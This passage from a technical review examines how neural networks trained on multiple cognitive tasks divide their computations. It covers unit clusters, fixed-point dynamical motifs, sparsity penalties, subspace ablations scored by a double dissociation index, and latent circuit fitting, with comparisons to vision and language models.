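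The network could also combine some of its skills. Yang and colleagues switched on the rule units for "respond in the opposite direction" and "respond from memory", and set the rule unit for the plain Go task to −1. The network then responded from memory in the opposite direction, as it did when it received that task's own rule signal. Combining rule signals this way failed for the matching tasks, so the network had learned only some of the relationships between its tasks.

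### The activation function

These clusters depended heavily on the activation function, which turns a unit's total input into its activity and has little to do with cognition. The main network used softplus, $\ln(1+e^x)$, which is always positive and has no upper limit. Yang and colleagues trained 256 networks with different activation functions, architectures, starting weights and penalties. Of those with softplus or the similar function ReLU, more than 80% developed more than five clusters. Of those with tanh, which runs from −1 to 1, or a version of tanh with negative values set to zero, about 80% had only two clusters, the fewest the method could report. All the networks in the comparison could do all 20 tasks.

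*Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs* (Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo, 2024) later found that the tanh networks were less different from the others than they had seemed. The study trained networks on 15 of the tasks in simplified form and compared periods within tasks, such as the delay or the response, instead of whole tasks. Similar periods grouped together in tanh networks much as they did in the others. These groups lay along directions that didn't line up with individual units, so a method that sorted units missed them.

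A small example shows why nonnegative activity favors giving each quantity its own unit. Let $a$ and $b$ both lie between 0 and 1. If each has its own unit, the activities are $a$ and $b$. If two units mix them, one carries $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other carries $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$, which is negative whenever $b$ is larger. A unit that can't go below zero would need a constant offset of about 0.71 to carry the second value, and that offset adds activity, which Driscoll and colleagues penalized in training. A tanh unit needs no offset, and the total squared activity is $a^2 + b^2$ either way, so giving each quantity its own unit has no advantage.

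This explanation must be incomplete, because the cut-off version of tanh is never negative either, yet it produced few clusters in the earlier study. But that comparison is hard to interpret because none of the simple recurrent networks with either kind of tanh learned all 20 tasks, so the result comes only from a more complicated, gated architecture. Saha and colleagues have since studied the problem by ablating subspaces instead of units.

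### Finding a network's fixed points

A list of clusters leaves out how they do their work. To find out, Driscoll and colleagues looked for *fixed points*, which are patterns of activity that don't change as long as the input stays the same. Their networks follow

$$\tau\frac{d\mathbf{h}}{dt} = -\mathbf{h} + \sigma(W_{\text{rec}}\mathbf{h} + W_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}),$$

where $\mathbf{h}$ is the activity of the units, $\mathbf{u}$ is the input, $\sigma$ is the activation function, and the two matrices and $\mathbf{b}$ come from training. At a fixed point $\mathbf{h}^*$ the right-hand side is zero. A computer searches for such points numerically, and Driscoll and colleagues also accepted points where activity changes very slowly compared with the length of a task.

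Close to a fixed point, a small disturbance $\delta$ changes in an almost linear way from one time step to the next:

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx J\,\delta_t.$$

Each eigenvalue of the matrix $J$ is the factor by which a disturbance in a particular direction grows or shrinks at each step. If every factor is smaller than 1 in size, the network returns to the fixed point, which is an attractor. If one is larger than 1, the network moves away in that direction, as it does at the saddle point where a decision begins. If a factor is close to 1, the disturbance barely grows or fades. The toy neuron has a factor of exactly 1, so without input every total is a fixed point. The leaky version, which keeps half its activity at each step, has a factor of 0.5 and a single fixed point at zero.

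*Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark* (Versteeg, McCart and colleagues, 2025) describes a simple case in which a network has to remember whether the latest pulse on each of three channels was positive or negative. Networks trained on this task usually have a stable fixed point for each of the eight possible memories. These points are arranged like the corners of a cube, with unstable points along the edges. A pulse pushes the activity past an unstable point to the next corner.

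The input changes from one period of a task to the next, so a network has a different set of fixed points in each period. To judge whether two periods or two tasks used the same one, Driscoll and colleagues changed the input gradually from $\mathbf{u}_1$ to $\mathbf{u}_2$:

$$\mathbf{u}_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\,\mathbf{u}_1 + \alpha\,\mathbf{u}_2.$$

They raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. If the relevant point moved smoothly and stayed equally stable, they counted it as shared. If it jumped or its stability changed, they counted two separate points. A finding of separate points is less certain than a finding of a shared one, because a different path between the two inputs might have connected the points smoothly.

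The method also requires the network's equations, which nobody has for a brain. Neuroscientists can fit a model to recordings and analyze the model instead, but Versteeg and colleagues warn that a model can reproduce the recordings almost perfectly and still have the wrong dynamics. They propose testing these fitting methods on artificial networks whose dynamics are known, including one trained on many cognitive tasks.

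### Dynamical motifs

A *dynamical motif* is a pattern of dynamics that recurs wherever a network does the same kind of computation. The simplest one that Driscoll and colleagues describe is a ring of fixed points. In a task where the network receives a direction, waits and then responds in that direction, activity settles at a point on the ring during the delay. Activity pushed off the ring returns to it, but activity doesn't drift along the ring, so its position stores the direction. During the delay, the ring lies in dimensions of activity that don't affect the output. When the fixation signal turns off, the ring tilts into dimensions that do, and the network responds in the stored direction.

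A network that learned both this task and the version with the opposite response used the same ring for both. The dynamics differed earlier, while the stimulus was on, when activity moved toward a different stable point in each task. After that, position on the ring corresponded to the direction of the coming response. During the delay in the opposite-direction task, therefore, the network was holding a response it had already computed rather than the stimulus. "Keeping a response ready" describes these dynamics better than "working memory", the term a psychologist would use for the task.

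Driscoll and colleagues tested whether a small network might share a ring simply because it has no room for two. Noise-free networks almost ten times as large also shared their motifs.

Networks trained on all 15 tasks used different motifs for working memory, depending on what they had to store. When a task required only a category, such as which half of the circle a stimulus was in, the network stored it with two separate attractors. When the exact direction mattered, it used a ring. In context tasks with two successive stimuli, it also had to store the strength of the first one, and the fixed points formed a plane. Several of the tasks that used the ring or the plane were decision-making tasks, in which the network had to compare the second stimulus with the first. The motifs therefore didn't follow the division between memory tasks and decision tasks.

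Silencing units supported this division. Silencing those involved in storing categories impaired the category tasks but not tasks that required an exact direction, and silencing those involved in storing directions had the opposite effect, which is a double dissociation within working memory. Driscoll and colleagues also silenced a cluster that was active during delayed responses. The fixed points during the stimulus hardly moved, but during the response the ring no longer tilted toward the output. They could therefore say which tasks needed the cluster and also what it contributed, which the transistor experiments on the microprocessor did not show.

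The match between clusters and motifs was only approximate. The boundaries between clusters depend on an arbitrary threshold, and for both kinds of memory Driscoll and colleagues silenced two neighboring clusters together. Some tasks shared little with the others, including the one that required an immediate response in the opposite direction. The tasks also combined a small number of components, such as "opposite", "delayed" and "modality 1". Driscoll and colleagues think that the networks' modular organization probably reflects this modular design, so less modular tasks might produce less reuse. Their tasks also involved no rhythms or continuously changing inputs, and a search for fixed points might miss the dynamics that such tasks require.

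### Learning a new task with old parts

If a network has reusable parts, it should learn a new combination of them quickly. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on every task except one, which required remembering a direction and responding in the opposite direction. They then froze all the existing connections and trained only those from a new rule unit, and the network learned the omitted task. In a network of 256 units, this means adjusting 256 weights and leaving the 65,536 recurrent weights unchanged.

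Other networks learned only two tasks before the new one. Those that had learned to respond in the opposite direction while the stimulus was visible, and in the same direction from memory, did about as well as networks trained on all the other tasks. When both earlier tasks called for responses in the same direction, learning was slow and varied from one network to another. These networks still reused their ring for the delay, but the new rule signal had to produce different dynamics during the stimulus. Networks with no earlier training did worst.

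This result is better evidence for the motifs than the clusters are, because it comes from a prediction about tasks the network had not yet learned. The benefit depended on whether the pair of earlier tasks contained both computations that the new task needed. Practicing a memory task was not enough by itself, since both pairs included the same one. Monkeys may benefit from something similar, since Tafazoli and colleagues found the same color code in two tasks with different responses.

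Later work has also looked at how motifs form. *Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (Hazelden and Shea-Brown, 2026) studies bifurcations, the moments in training when a fixed point appears, splits or changes its stability. Near a bifurcation, small changes to the weights can have very large effects on activity, almost all of them along one direction. Parts of the task that benefit from a change in that direction improve suddenly, while others stall or get worse. In a network learning 15 tasks, these periods of high sensitivity coincided with changes in the dynamics for remembering a direction. This doesn't show that learning one of the 15 tasks interfered with learning another, but Hazelden and Shea-Brown did find such interference in simpler networks. Parts that are separate at the end of training may therefore have interfered with each other while they formed.

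### Five kinds of economic choice

The networks of Yang and of Driscoll learned from correct answers at every moment, and any unit could both excite and inhibit others. Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026), in *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, used a more realistic setup. Of their 256 units, 80% could only excite and 20% could only inhibit. The networks learned by trial and error from rewards, as laboratory animals do. Twenty networks each learned five tasks that involved choosing between goods:

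- *Standard*: two goods in different quantities.
- *Risky*: two goods that also differ in the probability of getting them.
- *Bundles*: two pairs of goods.
- *Ternary*: three goods.
- *Sequential*: two goods shown one after the other, with a delay between them.

Before any offer appeared, when the network received only the rule signal, its activity for the first four tasks lay in largely the same subspace. Its activity for the sequential task lay in a nearly orthogonal subspace. The units also formed clusters, one shared by all five tasks, one for the ternary task and one for the sequential task. Silencing the sequential cluster impaired the sequential task and left the others mostly intact. Silencing the ternary cluster impaired only the ternary task, and silencing the shared cluster severely impaired all five.

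Battista and colleagues attribute the separate subspace to the sequential task's demand on working memory. This seems plausible, but the lesions don't separate working memory from decision-making. The double dissociation is between the sequential and ternary tasks, which both require a choice, and no lesion spared memory while abolishing choice. The sequential task also differs from the others in more than its delay, because each offer appears alone and the network has to wait for the second before comparing them. Leaving the first offer visible until the end would keep the order and remove the need to remember. If silencing the sequential cluster still impaired performance, "memory" would be the wrong label for the cluster's function.

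The recurrent connections help to explain why the sequential task might need something extra. They set up the same winner-take-all competition as in the circuit that Murray and colleagues studied, which can store the winning option. But during the delay in the sequential task, the network has received only one offer, so there is no winner yet, and it has to store the offer's value accurately enough to compare it with the next. Storing a graded quantity requires something more like a line or ring of fixed points than two competing attractors.

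A second division in these networks separates two steps within each task, valuing the offers and comparing them. The input connections did most of the valuing, and the recurrent connections did the comparing. When Battista and colleagues removed every recurrent connection, the networks could no longer choose, but their activity still reflected the value of each offer. In 50 networks trained with different values for one good, the average strength of the input connections carrying its quantity accounted for 84% of the variation in how much the networks' choices favored it. Comparing whole tasks would not have revealed this division, because all five tasks require both steps.

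Here too, networks learned the ternary, bundles and sequential tasks faster if they had first learned the standard task, and faster still if they had learned both the standard and risky tasks. Networks trained only on the ternary task could do the standard and risky tasks without further training, but networks trained only on the standard task failed the sequential task.

### Penalties on connections

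Connections in the brain use energy and take up space, so specialization could be a way of saving energy. Artificial networks have no metabolism, so they are useful for testing whether task demands alone can produce specialization, as *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Researchers can also add an artificial penalty for connections and see what changes.

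Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, did this with arithmetic. Their network had no recurrent connections, only three layers of 300 units between input and output. It received two seven-digit binary numbers, $a$ and $b$, and had to compute $a+b$, $ab$, $a^2$, $b^2$ and $a(a+b)$ at the same time, each in its own block of outputs. During training, the algorithm minimized

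$$\text{average error on the five rules} + l \times \text{penalty},$$

where $l$ is the strength of the penalty. In the main experiments this was an L1 penalty, which depends on the absolute size of each weight, $|w|$.

An L1 penalty pushes every weight toward zero with the same force, regardless of its size, so connections that contribute little disappear. The more common L2 penalty depends on $w^2$, and its push weakens as a weight shrinks. The push on a weight of 0.01 is only a hundredth of that on a weight of 1, so L2 leaves many small weights in place.

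To measure specialization, Shi and colleagues removed one weight at a time and recorded how much each rule's output changed, relative to the usual size of that output. For each rule, they kept the top quarter of the weights in each layer. Let $p_r$ be the share of a weight's total effect that falls on rule $r$. The weight's specialization is

$$z = \frac{\sum_r p_r^2 - \tfrac{1}{5}}{1 - \tfrac{1}{5}}.$$

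A weight that affects only one rule scores 1, one that affects two rules equally scores 0.375, and one that affects all five equally scores 0. The modularity score $M$ is the average of $z$, with more influential weights counting more.

Without a penalty, the median $M$ in the deepest block of weights, which leads into the third layer, was 0.277 at the end of training. It rose to 0.481 with an L1 penalty of strength 1 and 0.883 with a strength of 5, but a strength of 10 did not raise it further (0.874). The first block stayed comparatively unspecialized, so the network kept shared processing near the input and separated the rules later. An L2 penalty of strength 5 produced less specialization in the deeper blocks than L1 did.

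Shi and colleagues also did the reverse of an ablation, keeping only the weights selected for one rule and silencing the rest. In networks trained with the L1 penalty, each remaining piece computed its own rule well and did worse on the others. They could then connect these pieces in new ways. Feeding the output of the addition piece, together with $a$, into the multiplication piece gave $a(a+b)$, and so did computing $a^2$ and $ab$ separately and adding them. At penalty strengths of 5 and 10, both routes did at least as well as the full network on that rule. The pieces performed the same operations on inputs from a new source, which shows that "addition" and "multiplication" were more than names for outputs. Recombination also worked without a penalty, although the pieces were much larger, so reusable computations don't depend on sparsity, which mostly made them compact.

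The rise in $M$ partly reflects how Shi and colleagues set up and measured the task. Each rule had its own outputs, which gives the deepest layers an obvious way to divide, whereas Yang's networks used the same outputs for every task. Both the penalty and the score apply to single weights, so an unpenalized network could separate its rules along directions that mix many weights and still score low, just as tanh networks looked unspecialized when researchers sorted their units.

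Yang and colleagues had also tried L1 penalties, on both weights and activity, and found that these affected the number of clusters much less than the activation function did. The two results are compatible because many of the recurrent networks formed clusters without a penalty, and the number of clusters doesn't measure how exclusively each weight serves one rule.

### Wiring and limited resources

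In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) tested whether building separate modules into a network gives it separate functions. Their network had two modules of 25 recurrent units, and each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The correct answer depended on both digits, but the only information a module needed about the other's digit was whether it was odd or even, roughly one bit.

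They varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules. A standard measure of modular wiring is then

$$Q = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)},$$

which is 0 when the modules are fully connected to each other and 0.5 when they are completely separate. By the usual standards, a $Q$ above 0.4 is very modular. In this network it corresponds to a $p$ below about 0.11, or fewer than 70 of the 625 possible connections. Yet even there, the modules were only weakly specialized. Each carried a good deal of information about the other's digit, and specialization rose sharply only when almost no connections were left. Three different measures agreed on this. One trained a new decoder on each module, another silenced a module, and the third compared activity as one digit changed and the other stayed the same.

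So sparse connections between two parts of a wiring diagram don't show that the parts do different jobs. Seventy connections between modules can carry far more than one bit, and nothing in training discouraged their use.

Limited resources encouraged specialization more reliably. When both modules saw both digits, they divided the work mainly if each was too small to recognize both. Specialization was also weaker when the two digits were often the same, because knowing one then helped to identify the other. It also changed during a trial, depending on when information arrived and how much could pass between the modules, so a module that specialized in the left digit early in a trial could stop doing so a moment later.

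Béna and Goodman studied when a network separates two jobs that it could mix, and found that a shortage of units or connections made separation more likely. Driscoll and colleagues studied whether a network builds the same mechanism twice, and found that their large networks usually shared motifs instead, even though they had plenty of room. These findings are compatible, because a network can have specialized parts that each serve many tasks.

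### Learning tasks one after another

Whether a network learns tasks together or one at a time also affects how its units are divided among them. Adult animals usually learn laboratory tasks one at a time, so Yang and colleagues trained some networks in sequence, with a penalty for changing connections that earlier tasks relied on. In networks that had learned all the tasks at once, the distribution of FTV for the two context tasks had three peaks, one for each task's own units and one for the units they shared. After sequential training, most units fell into a single peak in the middle, so they took part in both tasks. The FTV distribution from recordings of the frontal cortex in monkeys doing similar tasks also had one broad peak.

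Yang and colleagues suggest that adult brains don't always find the tidiest solution because they have to preserve what they have already learned. The recordings fit that idea but are weak evidence for it. The histogram for tanh networks that learned all the tasks together also had a single peak, although a narrower one, so a single peak doesn't show that the order of learning caused it.

Whether a trained network has units devoted to a task therefore depends partly on its activation function, the penalties applied during training and the order in which it learns the tasks. None of these is part of what psychologists mean by working memory or decision-making. The motifs were less sensitive to such choices. Driscoll and colleagues tried 48 combinations of settings and found shared motifs in every kind of network they examined. If one of these networks has a ring of fixed points, there is good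 reason to look for a ring in the next one wherever a task requires holding a direction. There is much less reason to expect the ring to have its own cluster of units, or to expect every task that uses it to be labelled a memory task.

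## Separate functions in networks whose units are shared

Softplus networks trained on many cognitive tasks usually develop clusters of specialized units, while tanh networks mostly don't. Driscoll and colleagues found signs that tanh networks have a similar organization along directions that mix many units, which a search for clusters would miss. Saha and colleagues tested this by finding such directions and ablating them. They then looked for comparable divisions in vision and language models.

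### Three levels of modularity

The method looks for a matrix $Q$ that re-expresses a network's activity $\mathbf{h}$ in new coordinates, divided into three blocks:

$$\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{h} = [\,\mathbf{z}_A,\ \mathbf{z}_B,\ \mathbf{z}_{\text{res}}\,].$$

The first block is meant to carry function A, the second function B, and the third everything else. Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity by what $Q$ may do:

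- *Unit-level.* $Q$ may only reorder the units, so each function needs its own units.
- *Orthogonal.* $Q$ may rotate the space ($Q^\top Q = I$). The parts can then be directions that mix many units, but directions in different parts must be perpendicular.
- *Linear.* $Q$ may be any invertible matrix with a limited *condition number*, the ratio between the most and the least that it stretches any direction. The parts can then lie at an oblique angle to each other.

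Each level includes the one before it, because reordering units preserves lengths and angles, and a rotation is an invertible map with a condition number of 1.

The two-unit network that stored $a$ and $b$ along diagonal directions fails the first level and passes the second. A slightly different network needs the third. Suppose that

$$\mathbf{h} = (a+b,\; b),$$

and that the rest of the network reads $b$ from the second unit and gets $a$ by subtracting the second unit from the first. Silencing the second unit removes $b$, but the readout of $a$ now gives $a+b$. No pair of perpendicular directions gives a clean double dissociation here. The oblique map

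$$Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

turns $\mathbf{h}$ into $(a, b)$. Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back gives $(b, b)$, from which the readouts are 0 and $b$. Setting the second to zero gives $(a, 0)$, and the readouts are $a$ and 0. This map has a condition number of about 2.6. A map with an enormous condition number could magnify activity that barely varies and present it as a major part of the network.

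Allowing non-linear maps as well would make the test far too easy. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, a flexible enough non-linear map can match any neural network to any algorithm. They also tested language models whose weights were still random on a task that requires working out who receives an object in a sentence naming two people. Although the models couldn't do the task, a non-linear map matched their activity to a correct algorithm so well that swapping a variable's value between two sentences had the predicted effect every time.

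Restricting $Q$ to linear maps is therefore an important assumption. It also means that a network could fail all three levels and still separate two functions nonlinearly, so failure doesn't prove that they share a mechanism.

### Training the map and scoring an ablation

For recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues recorded activity during two tasks and left the network's own weights alone. They trained $Q$ together with two linear readouts. One readout had to produce the correct outputs for task A from $\mathbf{z}_A$ alone, and the other had to produce those for task B from $\mathbf{z}_B$ alone. Training minimized

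$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f_A(\mathbf{z}_A), y_A) + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(f_B(\mathbf{z}_B), y_B) + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}},$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the readouts, $y_A$ and $y_B$ are the correct outputs, and the last term keeps $Q$ within the chosen level. This rewards each part for containing enough information for its task, but nothing in it penalizes $\mathbf{z}_B$ for also containing information about A. A double dissociation is therefore not a direct consequence of the training objective. The procedure did favor one indirectly, since every 100 rounds it estimated how selective the ablations would be and kept the best version so far.

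The real test was to run the network on new trials while setting $\mathbf{z}_A$ or $\mathbf{z}_B$ to zero at every time step. The score is the *double dissociation index*:

$$\mathrm{DDI} = \max\big(0,\; \min(t_A, t_B) - \max(c_A, c_B)\big).$$

Here $t_A$ is the drop in accuracy on task A after ablating task A's own part, $c_A$ is the drop on task A after ablating task B's part, and $t_B$ and $c_B$ are the same for task B. The index subtracts the larger of $c_A$ and $c_B$ from the smaller of $t_A$ and $t_B$, so a large intended drop on one task can't make up for a missing one on the other.

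One of their experiments used a task that Valerio Mante and colleagues devised in 2013. A network receives noisy evidence about motion and color at the same time, and a context signal determines which of them it must report. Ten tanh networks gave these average accuracies with a linear $Q$:

| Part set to zero | Motion trials correct | Color trials correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.2% | 87.2% |
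| Motion | 50.8% | 83.6% |
| Color | 84.6% | 55.8% |
| Everything else | 72.4% | 72.0% |

The intended effects are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger collateral drop is 0.036, so these averages give a DDI of $0.314 - 0.036 = 0.278$. A perfect dissociation would score only about 0.37, because guessing gets half the trials right. Reordering and rotating the units gave scores near zero for every size of part that Saha and colleagues tried, so these networks are modular only at the third level.

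The last row shows that motion and color decisions also depend on something outside both parts. That could be a shared computation or redundant information about both features.

Saha and colleagues also used regression to find the direction that best predicted the strength of the motion and the one that best predicted the strength of the color. These directions predicted about three quarters of the variation, but deleting either one changed the network's accuracy by less than half a percentage point. An experimenter can therefore read information from a direction that the network hardly relies on.

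### Reversing a response and comparing two stimuli

The main experiment used networks that got more than 95% of trials right on each of 11 of the tasks from Yang and colleagues. Saha and colleagues compared *Anti*, in which the network responds in the direction opposite a stimulus, with *DM1*, in which it reports the stronger of two stimuli.

| | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Units that mainly vary in one task | 74% | 30% |
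| DDI, separate units | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| DDI, rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| DDI, linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the first row, a unit counts if its fractional task variance is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The unit-level scores come from assigning units to tasks by this measure. In the tanh network, a search for a better assignment raised the score only to 0.08. Silencing units did have effects, but the score was 0.00 because the collateral damage was at least as large as the weaker intended effect and the index turns negative values into zero.

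A response counts as correct if it is within 36 degrees of the target, so random responses would be right a fifth of the time, and an ablation that reduced the network to guessing would lower its accuracy by 75 to 80 percentage points. The softplus score of 0.73 is close to that. The tanh scores of 0.37 and 0.47 show partial separation, which confirms that tanh networks can have separable parts even when no group of units is specialized.

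The small drop from 0.73 to 0.70 in the softplus network must come from an imperfect search rather than from the network itself. Every rotation is also an allowed linear map, so a perfect search at the third level would score at least as high as one at the second. The linear scores are the best that Saha and colleagues found across all the sizes and condition-number limits they tried, so a typical setting would probably score lower.

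It is less clear what the ablation removed. The network reports a direction through the same output units in both tasks, so deleting the final response signal would probably have impaired both. The deleted activity must matter earlier, but the score doesn't show whether it is needed to register the stimulus, keep track of which rule applies or reverse the direction. It is therefore safer to describe this activity as necessary for Anti than as the part that reverses directions.

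### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues couldn't train $Q$ on correct answers in vision and language models, so they used pairs of examples. For vision, they repainted each of 800 photographs in the styles of 800 paintings, which gave 640,000 images. Two versions of the same scene formed a content pair, and two scenes in the same style formed a style pair. Training brought content pairs close together in one block of $\mathbf{z}$ and style pairs in another, relative to other images.

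The test images showed 100 new scenes in 100 new styles, so each image had 99 others with the same content and 99 with the same style. Saha and colleagues found each image's 99 nearest neighbors in each block. For the style ratio, they divided the average share of same-style neighbors in the style block by the average share in the content block. For the content ratio, they divided the average share of same-content neighbors in the content block by the average share in the style block. A ratio of 1 means the blocks do equally well. In Swin-Base, an image-recognition model, the style and content ratios were 1.1 and 1.0 for reordered units, 7.2 and 2.6 for a rotation, and 16.1 and 5.3 for a linear map. Most other vision models showed the same progression, but in the ResNet family the style block was hardly better at finding styles than the content block.

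For language, the pairs were paraphrases, which share a meaning, and sentences with the same grammatical structure but different content words. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the sentences with matching structure. Reordering GPT-2 XL's units did not separate meaning from syntax. With a linear map, the meaning block ranked the sentence with matching structure first only about a twentieth as often as the syntax block did, and the syntax block ranked the paraphrase first about a fifth as often as the meaning block did.

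Shared words might explain part of this. Saha and colleagues acknowledge that paraphrases often repeat words. They report little word-for-word overlap between structural matches. But in their published examples, every sentence about whales, dolphins or birds contains "through", "their" and "when", so a block that responded to these function words would look like a block for syntax.

Only the recurrent networks were ablated, although the paper's abstract also describes the vision and language results as dissociations under ablation. The discussion section leaves behavioral tests of the other models to future work. The missing ablations matter because deleting the motion and color directions found by regression had almost no effect, even though those directions also carried plenty of information. The retrieval results show that the blocks contain different information, but not that deleting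 the syntax block would make a model ungrammatical while leaving its grasp of meaning intact.

Ablations of other parts of language models give mixed results. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) identified the components that mattered most for each of six tasks in five models. When the components were whole attention heads and layers of units, ablating a task's own set reduced performance on that task barely more than ablating another task's set did. By one method of choosing components, the difference averaged 0.7 percentage points. Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks, though the important neurons changed from one example to the next. Li and Subramani didn't ablate subspaces, so the syntax and meaning blocks still need their own ablation test.

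Saha and colleagues also used the blocks to predict fMRI responses. The style block better predicted responses in early visual areas, which process texture and other simple features, and the content block better predicted responses in areas involved in recognizing objects. The brain data weren't used to train $Q$, so this result is evidence for the labels, but it doesn't show that the vision model uses the blocks separately.

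The language comparison is weaker. The meaning block predicted activity in the brain's language areas better than the syntax block did, but the syntax block did not predict better in any other set of areas. The model's undivided activity gave the best predictions. These results are consistent with language areas that respond to both syntax and meaning, but more to meaning.

### Labels that choose the division

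Saha and colleagues trained $Q$ with the names of two functions, so it could only find a division between those two. A flexible map might find a division for any labels. To test this in the motion and color networks, they compared each trained map with 100 random maps that stretched space by the same amounts but in different directions. The random maps had an average DDI of 0.0009, compared with 0.26 for the trained maps. Maps trained on shuffled answers scored 0.01. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base likewise gave ratios close to 1.

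These controls rule out spurious divisions, but a network can contain several real ones. In the two-unit network, deleting the diagonal directions separates a task that needs $a$ from one that needs $b$. One unit carries the sum of $a$ and $b$, and the other carries their difference. If the network also had one task that needed the sum and another that needed the difference, silencing individual units would separate those two. Both pairs of tasks would get a perfect score, so the experimenter's choice of tasks would determine which division counted as the network's functions.

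A better control would look for parts without using task labels and then check whether they match the labeled ones. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) describes a method that could find such parts. It uses only the activity itself and divides it into subspaces that depend on each other as little as possible, though the divisions are still fairly coarse. Saha and colleagues did not make this kind of comparison. If a search without labels also separated Anti from DM1 in the tanh network, there would be much more reason to think that the division is a property of the network rather than a product of the labels.

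### Tasks chosen to have nothing in common

Saha and colleagues chose Anti and DM1 because they consider the computations in the two tasks unrelated. A strong dissociation between them might therefore be little evidence about tasks that overlap. They tested this by applying the method to DM1 paired with its delayed version, and to DM1 paired with a version that has a second, irrelevant stimulus. The best scores over all settings were about 0.05 in softplus networks and close to zero in tanh networks. They also failed to separate the content of handwritten digit images from the digit's category, which the content already determines.

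These failures make the successes more credible, because they show that the method doesn't separate everything. But the result for the delayed task is not evidence that working memory and decision-making are inseparable. The delayed task requires everything that DM1 does, plus remembering the first stimulus. Damage to the shared comparison should impair both tasks, so even a network with an entirely separate memory store would fail the test for a *double* dissociation. The informative result would be a single dissociation, in which one ablation impaired the delayed task but spared DM1. The DDI would score that result as zero because it uses the weaker of the two intended effects.

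The battery also has no task that requires the network only to remember a direction and report it. All four tasks with a delay require it to compare or match two stimuli. Adding a pure memory task and publishing both accuracy drops for every pair of tasks would test the division between memory and decision much more directly than comparing Anti with DM1.

### Activity the network never produces

Setting part of a network's activity to zero can remove information and also give the rest of the network input unlike any it received in training. In the two-unit network with $a = 3$ and $b = 1$, deleting the direction for $a$ leaves activities of 0.71 and −0.71. The simple readouts in that example still worked, but a softplus unit's activity is never negative, apart from noise, so a value like −0.71 would be new to the rest of a softplus network.

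Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that several common interventions push networks into states that normal inputs don't produce. Some of these changes are harmless because they don't affect later layers. Others activate what they call hidden pathways. In their example, a small network recognizes a category when either of two units is active. They took an input from a different category and added the average difference in activity between the two categories to the network's activity. The network then gave the intended answer, but through a third unit that no real example of the category ever activated. Someone who checked only the answer would have concluded that the intervention had worked through the normal mechanism.

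An intervention can also have no apparent effect in one context but change the network's behavior in another. A finding that an ablation spares a task therefore applies only to the kinds of trial that the experimenter ran.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, estimated how much of the damage from replacing a component's activity comes from false information rather than missing information. They replaced the activity with the constant that did the least damage. Any constant removes all of the component's information about the input, so if zero does more damage than the best constant, the extra damage must come from giving the rest of the model false information. For the median component in GPT-2 small, using the best constant did 11% as much damage as using zero and 33% as much as replacing the activity with its average.

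Saha and colleagues report only ablations to zero, which may introduce false information into the network. The DDI partly guards against this, because an intervention that disrupted the whole network would impair both tasks and score badly. The random maps also help, since deleting equally large parts at random produced almost no dissociation. But neither control rules out false information that affects only one task. Saha and colleagues could test for this by replacing $\mathbf{z}_A$ with its average, or with its value from another trial, and measuring how far the altered activity is from anything the network normally produces. If the tanh score stayed near 0.47, this objection would be much weaker.

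### Fitting a small circuit to a large network

Langdon and Engel (2025), in *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks*, also look for a few meaningful directions in a large network, but they require those directions to interact. They trained recurrent networks of 50 units on a version of the motion and color task, and then fitted a much smaller circuit to the activity:

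$$\mathbf{h} \approx E\mathbf{x}, \qquad \frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + f(w\,\mathbf{x} + w_{\text{in}}\mathbf{u}).$$

The circuit has eight nodes, whose activities form the vector $\mathbf{x}$. Two represent the context, two the direction of motion, two the color and two the choice. The matrix $w$ contains the connections between nodes, $\mathbf{u}$ is the task input, and $f$ sets negative values to zero. Each column of $E$ is a direction in the large network that corresponds to one node. The fitting procedure adjusts $w$ and $E$ together so that the small circuit reproduces the large network's activity and gives the right answers.

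In one network, the fitted circuit accounted for 96% of the variance in activity. In this circuit, each motion and color node excites the choice it supports. The motion-context node inhibits the color nodes, and the color-context node inhibits the motion nodes, so irrelevant evidence has little effect on the choice.

A good fit alone wouldn't establish that the large network works this way. But if the small circuit is right, its connections should also appear in the large network's connection matrix $W$:

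$$E^\top W E \approx w.$$

The fitting procedure never used $W$, so this is a real prediction. The two sets of connections correlated at 0.89.

Langdon and Engel then altered the mechanism. Changing the connection from node $j$ to node $i$ corresponds to adding a multiple of $\mathbf{e}_i\mathbf{e}_j^\top$ to $W$, where $\mathbf{e}_i$ and $\mathbf{e}_j$ are columns of $E$. This changes many of the large network's connections in a coordinated pattern. As the small circuit had predicted, weakening the inhibition from motion context to color made color influence choices on motion trials, and weakening the excitation from "red" to "right" made the network choose right less often on color trials.

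Saha and colleagues' ablations show that motion and color decisions can fail separately. The fitted circuit also explains how the network chooses between motion and color, and it predicts which error follows from weakening a given connection. The circuit can separate the steps within a single task, while $Q$ only separates the requirements of different tasks.

Circuit-level detail can distinguish networks that would look alike in an ablation. Tolmachev and Engel (2025), in *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, fitted small circuits to networks with different activation functions. ReLU and sigmoid networks inhibited the irrelevant evidence. In tanh networks, the context instead pushed the nodes for the irrelevant feature so close to their maximum activity that further input hardly changed them. Both kinds of network could have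 separable parts for motion and color.

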